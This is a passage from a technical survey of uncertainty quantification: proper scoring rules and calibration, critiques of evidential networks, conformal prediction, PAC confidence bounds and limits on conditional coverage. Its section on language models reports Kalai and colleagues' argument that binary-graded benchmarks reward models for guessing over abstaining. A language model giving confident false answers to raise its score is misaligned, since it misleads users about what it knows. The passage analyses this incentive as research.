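The exact equality also requires infinitely many members and no regulariser, though Dern and colleagues prove that a small regulariser changes the result only slightly. They don't conclude that ensembles are useless. A prediction that would change in a larger network is often doubtful, so the spread can still help to find mistakes. No theorem here relates the spread of a deep ensemble to the chance that its answer is wrong, so how often the spread helps has to be measured in experiments.

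## Theorems about networks trained to report their own uncertainty

Dropout and ensembles estimate uncertainty from the variation among several predictions. A network can also learn to output its uncertainty directly if training rewards correct reports. Training minimises a loss, which is a function of the network's output and the true label, so whether it rewards correct reports depends on that function.

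### What a proper scoring rule rewards

The Brier score is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, because only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. A scoring rule is merely *proper* if other predictions can also reach that minimum. The negative-logarithm score is strictly proper too. It is called log loss or cross-entropy when a network trains on it, and most classifiers minimise it.

Suppose that frames of a certain sort contain a pedestrian with probability $q$ and the network outputs $p$. Its expected log loss, and the derivative of that loss, are

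$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The derivative is negative when $p<q$ and positive when $p>q$, so the expected loss is smallest at $p=q$. With $q=0.7$, the expected loss is 0.611 at $p=0.7$, 0.693 at $p=0.5$ and 0.765 at $p=0.9$.

This argument lets $p$ vary freely for each input. A network has one set of weights for all inputs, and the weights with the lowest total loss may give wrong probabilities nearly everywhere. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the function $\sigma$. Half the examples have label 0 and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have label 1 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. The correct probability of label 1 is therefore 0 for inputs below −1, 0.5 between −1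 and 1, and 1 above 1.

Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives about 0.79 at $x=0.9$, where the correct value is 0.5, and about 0.83 at $x=1.1$, where it is 1. Logistic regression can also output a constant 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss. Minimising a proper loss can therefore select a miscalibrated model over a calibrated one, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

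### When a low loss does imply calibration

Błasiok and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper loss, a two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing function would lower its expected loss. Such a function $\kappa$ replaces every output $v$ with $\kappa(v)$, regardless of the input. For example, suppose only 60% of the frames with output 0.8 contain a pedestrian. Changing 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the average loss on those frames and doesn't affect the loss on the others. If every output already matches the share of frames with that output that contain a pedestrian, no replacement can lower the expected loss, because the loss is proper.

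A network can't be expected to compute every possible $\kappa$, including ones that jump abruptly, so the useful version of the result allows only gradual adjustments. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of label 1 and $y$ the label. The *smooth calibration error* is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that never change faster than their input. The *post-processing gap*, $\mathrm{pGap}(f)$, is the most that one could reduce the expected squared error by adding such an adjustment to the output, with the result kept between 0 and 1. The theorem is

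$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

For instance, if no gradual adjustment would cut the squared error by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. A similar result holds for the log loss when the adjustments are made to the logits.

The condition explains the failure of logistic regression, which cannot change the shape of its curve. A deep network could compute such an adjustment with an extra layer or two, so a well-trained one should gain little from it. Błasiok and colleagues prove this for an idealised procedure that minimises squared error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the network's complexity. If an adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity, the trained network's smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. They give only informal reasons to think that ordinary gradient descent behaves this way.

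The theorem also concerns the loss over the whole population, whereas training lowers the loss on a finite sample. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain the overconfident image classifiers of 2017. Those networks fitted small datasets almost exactly, so the simple adjustments covered by the theorem could not lower the training loss further but could still lower the loss on new data substantially. Temperature scaling is one such adjustment, and its large effect on Guo's ResNet fits the explanation. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal, which would explain why many of them are better calibrated.

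### How an evidential network reports its uncertainty

Calibration alone does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Evidential networks are meant to do so through the distribution over class probabilities that they output. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, set out the usual recipe, which goes back to Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir in 2018:

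1. The last layer gives each of the $K$ classes a score, and a function that is never negative, such as ReLU or the exponential, turns the score into *evidence* $e_k$.
2. Adding 1 gives $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. These numbers are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which assigns to each set of class probabilities $\pi$ a density proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{\alpha_k-1}$.
3. The network's probability for class $k$ is the mean of this distribution, $\alpha_k/S$, where $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$. A larger $S$ makes the distribution narrower.
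4. The *vacuity*, $K/S$, is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence grows. Users read it as epistemic uncertainty.

Here are four invented frames for a detector with the classes "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "neither". The last column gives the standard deviation of the pedestrian probability under the Dirichlet distribution.

| Frame | Evidence | $\alpha$ | $S$ | Class probabilities | Vacuity | Std. dev. |
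|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 0, 0 | 18, 1, 1 | 20 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.065 |
| B | 179, 9, 9 | 180, 10, 10 | 200 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| D | 99, 99, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.027 |

If an ordinary classifier output the probabilities for C and D, the user could not tell the two inputs apart. On the evidential reading, C is unfamiliar, while D is a familiar but ambiguous kind of input. This reading is justified only if training makes $S$ reflect how much the network has learned about inputs like the one it is given.

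### Why the loss does not determine the evidence

One common loss is the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, it comes to

$$\sum_{k}\Bigl(y_k - \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\Bigr)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k(S-\alpha_k)}{S^2(S+1)}.$$

The first sum depends only on the class probabilities, so it is the same for A and B. The second is the variance of the distribution, 0.0088 for A and 0.0009 for B. It doesn't involve the label, so more evidence lowers the loss whether the answer is right or wrong. The loss is 0.0238 for A and 0.0159 for B if the frame shows a pedestrian, and about 1.724 and 1.716 if it shows a cyclist.

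*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that a network has no incentive to report its uncertainty faithfully when it outputs a distribution over probabilities and is trained on a convex loss, such as the log loss, averaged over that distribution. The average is never lower than the loss at the distribution's mean, so a distribution concentrated at a single point always minimises the loss. For a coin, the best report is therefore complete certainty about its bias, whether the network has seen ten tosses or ten million.

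Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of suitable data. A proper scoring rule works for class probabilities because the labels are draws from the true probabilities. No dataset contains draws from a "true" distribution over class probabilities, because the class probabilities for a given input are fixed and the uncertainty about them is the learner's own. They infer that learning such a distribution needs a prior, as in Bayesian inference.

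In practice, evidential methods add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the uniform Dirichlet distribution in row C. This stops the evidence from growing without limit, but Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that $\lambda$ then decides how large it becomes. For the log-loss version, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum, the result is

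$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. With true probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, a weight of 0.1 gives $\alpha = (10, 1.5, 1.5)$ and a vacuity of 0.23. A weight of 0.01 gives $(91, 6, 6)$ and a vacuity of 0.03. Both figures are for infinite data, when epistemic uncertainty about a familiar input should be zero. The penalty also distorts the class probabilities, since the confidence in "pedestrian" is 0.77 in one case and 0.88 in the other instead of 0.9.

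Comparison with exact Bayesian inference shows why the learned uncertainty does not depend on the sample size. Suppose there are no inputs, only $N$ labels from one source, and a share $f_k$ belong to class $k$. Starting from the uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives $\alpha_k = 1 + N f_k$. Minimising the evidential loss gives $\alpha_k = 1 + f_k/\lambda$. The fixed number $1/\lambda$ replaces $N$ because the loss applies the penalty to every training example instead of once to the whole dataset. Setting $\lambda = 1/N$ would restore the Bayesian answer in this simple case. Bengs and colleagues consider letting $\lambda$ fall with $N$, but object that someone outside the learner would still be setting its uncertainty.

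Bengs and colleagues also claimed that the uncertainty cannot vanish if $\lambda$ is too large and does not shrink as data accumulate if $\lambda$ is too small. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs gave a single-point distribution an entropy of 0, when its differential entropy is minus infinity. With this corrected, the claim about small $\lambda$ fails. The claim about large $\lambda$ holds in a stronger form, since Shen and colleagues' formula leaves some uncertainty at every positive $\lambda$.

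Other evidential methods, including many for regression, apply the loss to the averaged prediction rather than averaging the loss. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, show that this no longer pushes the network towards certainty but leaves the evidence undetermined. For a classifier, the loss then depends only on the ratios $\alpha_k/S$, so A and B have the same loss and training favours neither. Jürgens and colleagues also prove a similar ambiguity for deep evidential regression, the method that Sicking and colleagues singled out for how easily it splits aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

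Jürgens and colleagues also propose judging the reported uncertainty against a *reference distribution*, which is the distribution of predictions at an input that would result from training ordinary networks on many newly drawn training sets of the same size. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on which data happened to be available. The reference distribution varies with the architecture and optimiser, and they don't claim that it is the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their theorem on penalised losses shows only that, for any source of data, there is some $\lambda$ and some input at which the evidential report differs from the reference. It leaves open whether a well-chosen $\lambda$ could come close, which they examined by simulation.

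### What the experiments found

The simulation had one input $x$, drawn between 0 and 0.5, and two classes, one with probability $0.5 + 0.4\sin 2\pi x$. Jürgens and colleagues trained ordinary networks on 100 fresh datasets to estimate the reference distribution, then compared evidential networks of the same design with it. Without a penalty, averaging the loss gave almost no uncertainty, as the theory predicts. With six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5, the reported distributions differed greatly from the reference, both in regions with training data and in regions without. They also trained each method 40 times on the same 1,000 examples. When the loss applied to the averaged prediction, the evidence varied greatly between runs, and a penalty reduced this variation.

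Shen and colleagues tested several penalised methods on real data. As the training set grew, test accuracy improved but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The reported aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a property of the data, varied with $\lambda$.

The coin-toss simulation by Bengs and colleagues is harder to interpret. They measured the entropy of the best distribution, which could range from 0 (certainty) to 9.97 (the uniform distribution). With no penalty, the entropy was 0 at every sample size. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a fair coin, it fell from 7.4 after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000, which is roughly how epistemic uncertainty should behave. The entropy was also the same, 6.53, for 100 tosses at $\lambda=0.1$ and 10,000 tosses at $\lambda=10$. This would happen if the penalty were applied once to the whole dataset, but not if it were applied to every example. These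 results therefore don't support the claim that the uncertainty persists with infinite data. That claim rests on Shen's formula and experiments.

### Why evidential networks can still detect unusual inputs

Evidential networks have nevertheless done well at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that this task needs only a ranking of inputs. If a network trained on cats and dogs assigns less evidence to a bird than to a cat or a dog, a threshold can separate them, even if the amount of evidence has no meaning of its own.

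Shen and colleagues compare the methods with *energy-based* detectors, which train an ordinary classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated logits is large on familiar inputs and small on unusual ones. In an evidential network, $S$ corresponds to that sum. Training pushes $S$ towards about $1/\lambda$ on familiar inputs, and some versions also train on unusual inputs, pushing it down towards $K$ there. On this account, a smaller $\lambda$ should widen the difference and improve detection. Detection did improve when they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested with four sources of unusual images, including house numbers and clothing. But a smaller $\lambda$ also moves the reported vacuity closer to zero on every familiar input, however little data the network has seen, so vacuity did not become a better measure of uncertainty.

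Shen's formula applies to inputs like those in the training data. It does not guarantee low evidence for other inputs, and a network trained without unusual examples may assign any amount of evidence to them.

### The defenders' reply and the repairs

Defenders of the method have mostly worked on a different fault. Pandey and Yu report that one standard evidential network reached 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, far below an ordinary softmax network. They prove that if a network gives a training example zero evidence for every class, as in row C, the gradient of the loss on that example is zero. The network then learns nothing from the example, even though it most needs to learn from unfamiliar examples. They fix this by adding the term $-\tfrac{K}{S}\log e_{\text{true}}$ to the loss, where $e_{\text{true}}$ is the evidence for the correct class and training treats $K/S$ as a constant. With exponential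 evidence, the added gradient has the same size as the vacuity, so it is largest at zero evidence and shrinks as evidence grows.

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, extend the repair to a family of evidence functions and test it on four image datasets, on learning from few examples and on restoring damaged pictures of faces. They cite the critics and call their work "orthogonal" to the question of what evidential uncertainty means. They also defend the original method's high uncertainty at class boundaries and far from the training data as a deliberate choice that prevents overconfident errors. This high uncertainty may make the network more cautious, but it doesn't answer the critics, because the added term helps the network learn the right class without tying $S$ to the amount of data.

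To address this critique, Shen and colleagues propose training many ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of their predictions. The loss compares this distribution with actual samples of class probabilities, which Bengs and colleagues said were missing. The same three critics argued in 2023 that virtually no proper scoring rule exists for such distributions, but that result concerns losses computed from labels, so it does not apply to this method.

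Because the subsets differ, the spread reflects dependence on the data, much as in Jürgens's reference distribution. In the tests, the reported uncertainty fell as the data grew, and the method was among the best at detecting unusual inputs and likely mistakes, especially on CIFAR-100. The method requires training all the extra networks, but the finished network still needs only one pass per input. Shen and colleagues leave to future work a proof that the method's uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data.

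### What theory says about language models' confidence

A language model first learns to predict text by minimising log loss, and later training adjusts it to answer questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage produces false statements because it favours calibration. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model that gives each of the 365 dates probability 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but a date drawn from those probabilities is wrong 364 times out of 365.

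Their theorem covers errors in general. Let $\hat p$ be the distribution of text the model generates and $p$ that of its training text, which they assume to contain no errors. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones $\mathcal V$ and errors $\mathcal E$. Now use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability exceeds $1/|\mathcal E|$, and test it on an equal mixture of training text and random errors. If this classifier is wrong with probability $\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}$, the share of errors in the model's own output satisfies

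$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that $\hat p$ and $p$ assign to the statements above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the derivative of the log loss as those statements' probabilities are scaled up or down together. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training should make $\delta$ small. This is Błasiok's argument with rescaling as the only permitted adjustment.

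For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many prompts have an answer that appears exactly once in the training data. Suppose these make up 20% of 100 million training examples, and each question has 364 wrong answers. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is then at least about 18% minus $\delta$. A model that always replies "I don't know" escapes the bound because it doesn't reproduce the distribution of its training text, which makes $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that every language model must hallucinate.

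The theorem uses a very weak definition of calibration. It involves a single threshold, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over all statements satisfies it perfectly. A small $\delta$ therefore doesn't show that nine in ten answers with confidence 0.9 are right. The bound is also weaker when a question has many valid answers, because $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is then large.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which this work builds, had no prompts and no notion of truth beyond the training source. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 theorem adds prompts and lets valid statements include ones that the training text lacks. But it takes the division into valid and false statements as given and still assumes error-free training text. Kalai and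 colleagues expect the errors in real training text to make hallucination worse.

They argue that false answers persist after later training because of how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

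They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t=0.9$ a mistake costs 9 points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of −1, and one with a 95% chance scores 0.5. This rewards a model for knowing which side of the target it is on, but not for stating the right probability, since an answer with confidence 0.91 earns the same as one with 0.99. A proper scoring rule would distinguish them.

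The proof that guessing is worthwhile applies to a test-taker who maximises the expected score. How far developers' training pushes real models towards that behaviour is an empirical question. A survey of benchmarks cannot answer it, because it shows only how the benchmarks award points.

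## Guarantees computed from held-out data

The theorems about losses and evidential networks depend on what training does to the weights. Conformal prediction and related methods leave the trained network unchanged and use held-out examples to set a threshold or an interval. Their guarantees depend on an assumption about the data rather than the network.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common form of conformal prediction is *split* conformal prediction, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, trace back to 2002. It needs a *score* that is large when a label fits the network's output badly. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability of the label. For a numerical prediction, it is usually the distance between the prediction and the true value. To get coverage of $1-\alpha$:

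1. Train the network on one part of the data and keep $n$ labelled examples aside for calibration.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true label.
3. Set the threshold $\hat q$ to the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, $k$ is $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, the output contains every class with a probability of at least 0.28. A frame with probabilities of 0.90 for "pedestrian", 0.05 for "cyclist" and 0.05 for "neither" gets only "pedestrian". A frame with 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 gets both "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

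The proof uses only the order of the scores. Examples are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one source. The network never trained on the 99 calibration examples or the new one, so their 100 scores are also exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains its true label exactly when its score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This means its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

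In general, coverage without ties is $k/(n+1)$, which lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Here these limits are 90% and 91%, and coverage is exactly 90% because $0.9 \times 100$ is a whole number. Ties can only raise coverage. A poor network produces larger sets because it gives true labels high scores, which raise the threshold.

An engineer usually calibrates only once and may not get the average coverage of 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the coverage from a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution, here with variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. With 99 examples, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and coverage falls below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

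*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) raises the same objection to sets of 100 examples and proposes a guarantee for the single calibration set instead of an average over such sets. The Beta distribution shows that if the engineer uses the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, at least 95% of calibration sets give a coverage of 90% or more. The prediction sets get larger, since average coverage rises to 95%.

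### An interval around the confidence

*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts an interval around the probability that the network's most likely label is correct, which a prediction set doesn't tell the user. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes guarantees that hold for all but a small share of possible calibration sets.

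Park and colleagues sort the calibration examples into $K$ bins by the network's confidence, as for the ECE, and count the right answers in each. The count is like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a method from 1934, gives bounds on the coin's true bias. Suppose $s$ of $m$ predictions in a bin are right. If $S$ is the number of right answers in $m$ predictions with accuracy $\theta$, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of error, the interval runs between the smallest and largest $\theta$ for which

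$$\mathbb{P}_\theta(S \ge s) \ge \tfrac{\beta}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_\theta(S \le s) \ge \tfrac{\beta}{2}.$$

Each bin's interval excludes only accuracies that would make the observed count very unlikely. To make all $K$ intervals hold simultaneously with probability $1-\delta$, Park and colleagues allow each one an error probability of $\delta/K$. With 20 bins and $\delta=0.01$, each bin gets 0.0005.

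| Right answers in the bin | One bin, 95% guarantee | 20 bins, joint 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

The interval bounds the share of correct answers among all inputs whose confidence falls in the bin. The share among night frames alone can lie outside it, just as a network that is calibrated overall can be miscalibrated on night frames.

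On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Park and colleagues calibrated a 101-layer ResNet with 20,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. The intervals contained the measured accuracy in every bin. Park and colleagues then used Clopper–Pearson intervals to combine a fast network with a slow one, which saves computation. The fast network answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the slow one answers otherwise.

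A lower threshold saves more time but causes more errors. The extra errors can come only from images that the fast network answers and the two networks disagree on. The algorithm bounds the number of these images and how often each network is right on them. It then picks the lowest threshold for which the extra error is provably at most a chosen limit, here 2 percentage points.

| Method | Error | Operations per image (billions) |
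|---|---|---|
| Slow network alone | 22.32% | 7.83 |
| Threshold from temperature-scaled confidence | 22.22% | 6.83 |
| Threshold from bin averages | 24.54% | 4.62 |
| Threshold from Clopper–Pearson bounds | 23.26% | 5.33 |

The limit was therefore 24.32%. Using the average accuracy in each bin, without allowing for sampling error, gave a result slightly above it. Using the proven bounds kept the result under it and saved 32% of the operations.

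Park and colleagues also tested a simulated robot whose learned policy was safe in only about 30% of runs. A second network predicted from camera images whether the robot could still stop safely, and a threshold with the same kind of bound kept the rate of unsafe runs within the chosen limit. The robot reached its goal less often as a result. Both guarantees assume that test data come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and Park and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial examples.

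### Calibration error that bins can hide

Park's guarantee applies to bins, but many calibration methods, such as temperature scaling, output a continuous range of confidences. Perfect calibration requires each confidence to match the network's accuracy on the inputs that receive it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that no fixed set of bins can establish this.

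Suppose half the predictions in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0 have confidence 0.85 and are always right, while the other half have confidence 0.95 and are right 80% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin's gap is zero, even though every confidence in it is off by 0.15. Splitting the bin at 0.9 would reveal the error, but the same cancellation can happen inside the smaller bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the calibration error, but that for any set of bins some distribution has a binned error of zero and a true error, measured as a root mean square, of at least 0.49. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how smoothly accuracy varies with confidence, and nobody can verify that assumption from data.

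They looked for the effect in a VGG16 network on ImageNet, after rescaling its confidence with *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to held-out labels. The calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, but it was at least twice as large with finer bins. The ECE of 1.26% that Guo's group reported after temperature scaling could therefore also be too low.

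A finite test set pushes the estimate the other way. If a bin holds 100 predictions with confidence 0.9 and is calibrated, the share of right answers will typically differ from 0.9 by about 3 points. The usual estimate counts these chance gaps as miscalibration, and the gaps grow with more bins because each bin holds fewer predictions. Kumar and colleagues reduce this bias with a correction from meteorology. They subtract an estimate of what chance would produce from each bin's squared gap. This estimate is $\hat y(1-\hat y)/(m-1)$, where $\hat y$ is the share of right answers and $m$ is the number of predictions in the bin. The number of examples needed to estimate the error of a method with $B$ possible outputs then grows with $\sqrt{B}$ instead of $B$.

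That correction works only for a method with finitely many possible outputs, so their main remedy is to limit the outputs to a finite set. The *scaling-binning calibrator* first fits a smooth curve, as Platt scaling does. It then forms bins with equal numbers of examples and replaces each output with the curve's average value in its bin. Since the confidence can take only $B$ values, a tester can measure the accuracy at each one.

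An older method, histogram binning, also has finitely many outputs, but it uses the average label in each bin. Labels are 0 or 1 and vary much more than the values of a smooth curve, so their averages need more data. To reach a calibration error of $\epsilon$, histogram binning needs a number of examples proportional to $B/\epsilon^2$, and scaling-binning a number proportional to $B + 1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 bins and an error of 0.02, these are 250,000 and 2,600, before unspecified constants. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration examples and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. The theorem holds only if the curve satisfies several regularity conditions, and it bounds the average error over all inputs, whereas Park's intervals hold for each bin.

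### Why coverage for each input is out of reach

Both conformal sets and Park's intervals average over inputs. Barber and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor's intervals can be right for 95% of all patients and for none of those under 25. Each patient would prefer *conditional coverage*, a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ at every input $x$:

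$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman, that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage, meaning coverage at each input, for every distribution. If inputs are continuous, any method with this guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

The argument starts with any distribution, any input $x$ and any response $y$, however absurd, such as a fall in blood pressure of a million units. We then change the distribution so that patients extremely close to $x$ always have a response near $y$. If such patients make up one in a billion of the population, a dataset of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, so the probability that the method's interval at $x$ contains $y$ is nearly the same under both distributions. This probability must be at least $1-\alpha$ under the changed distribution,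 so it must be at least $1-\alpha$ under the original too. The same holds for every real number $y$, and an interval that contains each of them with probability at least $1-\alpha$ has infinite length on average.

The argument also applies to classifiers. With three classes, each label must be in the set with probability at least 0.9, so the average set has at least 2.7 labels. Digital images are not strictly continuous, but any particular image is so rare that this makes almost no difference.

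Barber and colleagues then ask whether a weaker promise is possible, namely coverage of $1-\alpha$ for every group of inputs that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. There is a crude way to get it. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 10%, run split conformal prediction with a target of 99%. Misses then happen on 1% of all inputs, and even if they all fall in a single group of 10%, that group still has 90% coverage. The intervals are much wider than a 90% target would normally require. Barber and colleagues prove that nothing essentially better exists. If $L(c)$ is the shortest average length that gives overall coverage $c$ when the distribution is known, every method that keeps the promise has an average length of at least

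$$\inf_{0\le c\le 1}\ \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\,L(1-c\,\alpha\delta).$$

At $c=1$ this is the length of the crude method. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to variants that sometimes output an empty set.

The guarantee is too strong because it applies to every conceivable group of inputs. When inputs are continuous, no two examples have exactly the same input, so one possible group contains only the inputs whose responses turned out to be extreme. The intervals must cover that group too, so they have to be wide enough to include extreme responses at every input.

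The guarantee becomes useful when the groups are restricted. With a fixed list of separate groups, such as day and night frames, an engineer can calibrate each one with its own examples. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each sufficiently large group and give an input the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. The length of the resulting intervals depends on the *VC dimension* of the collection, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If this dimension is much smaller than $\delta n/\log^2 n$, the intervals are close to the best of their form. If it is at least $2n+2$ for almost every choice of points, the crude method is again nearly the best possible, at least for guarantees that cover all exchangeable data.

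This second condition matters for images. One natural collection of groups is the set of all balls, where a ball contains every input within some distance of a centre. In $d$ dimensions, this collection has VC dimension $d+1$. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, so in raw pixel space the negative result applies to any dataset of up to about 75,000 examples.

Another way to weaken the aim is to predict something less variable than the response, such as the median response of patients like $x$. In *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, Medarametla and Candès (2021) prove that any distribution-free interval that contains this median with probability $1-\alpha$ must also contain the response itself with at least that probability. The interval therefore can't shrink to a point as data accumulate, even though the median is a single number. They cite a similar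 limit that Barber proved in 2020 for responses that are either 0 or 1, where the interval is for the probability of a 1 given the input, such as the probability that this frame contains a pedestrian. Without further assumptions, then, more data can't remove the epistemic part of the uncertainty and leave only the aleatoric part.

### What work of 2025 and 2026 recovers

Most recent methods accept these limits and widen the range of averages over which coverage holds. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, describe them in one framework. Let $a(x)$ be the probability of a miss at input $x$, and let $f$ be a function that assigns each input a non-negative weight. The weighted miss rate is

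$$\bar a(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,a(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}.$$

If $f$ is 1 for night frames and 0 for all others, $\bar a(f)$ is the miss rate at night. If $f$ is a bump around one image, $\bar a(f)$ is the miss rate among similar images. Requiring $\bar a(f) \le \alpha$ for every possible $f$ is the same impossible demand as before. A 2025 method by Gibbs and colleagues achieves this bound for every group in any finite list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap.

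Lee and Ren allow much larger collections of weights but no longer require the limit to hold for each one. Instead, they control the root mean square of $\bar a(f)$ over the collection, with an exact finite-sample guarantee. If that figure is at most 0.1, the miss rate can exceed 0.2 in at most a quarter of the neighbourhoods. In their experiments, when ordinary conformal sets already had good conditional coverage, Lee and Ren's sets were about the same size. A user still can't tell whether a given input lies in a neighbourhood with a high miss rate.

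Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, examines how low conditional coverage can be for a method already in use. One bound follows from Markov's inequality and holds for every conformal method without new assumptions, but it is too weak to reassure a patient. If the average miss rate is at most $\alpha$, at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs have coverage of at least $1-\alpha/\delta$. For a 95% target and $\delta = 0.1$, this guarantees only that at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%.

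A tighter bound uses the variance $V$ of coverage across inputs and replaces $1-\alpha/\delta$ with

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{V(1-\delta)/\delta}.$$

On CIFAR-10, Colombo estimated a variance of about 0.007, which would raise the 50% to about 70%. But the estimate comes from the share of hits among each input's nearest neighbours, of which there were only about eight. With eight neighbours, chance alone produces a variance of about 0.006 even if coverage is 95% everywhere, so most of the estimate may be noise. The theorem also needs a limit on the estimator's error at every input, and finding that limit faces the same obstacle as guaranteeing conditional coverage. An error of 0.01 would lower the 70% to about 46%, below the bound that needs no estimate.

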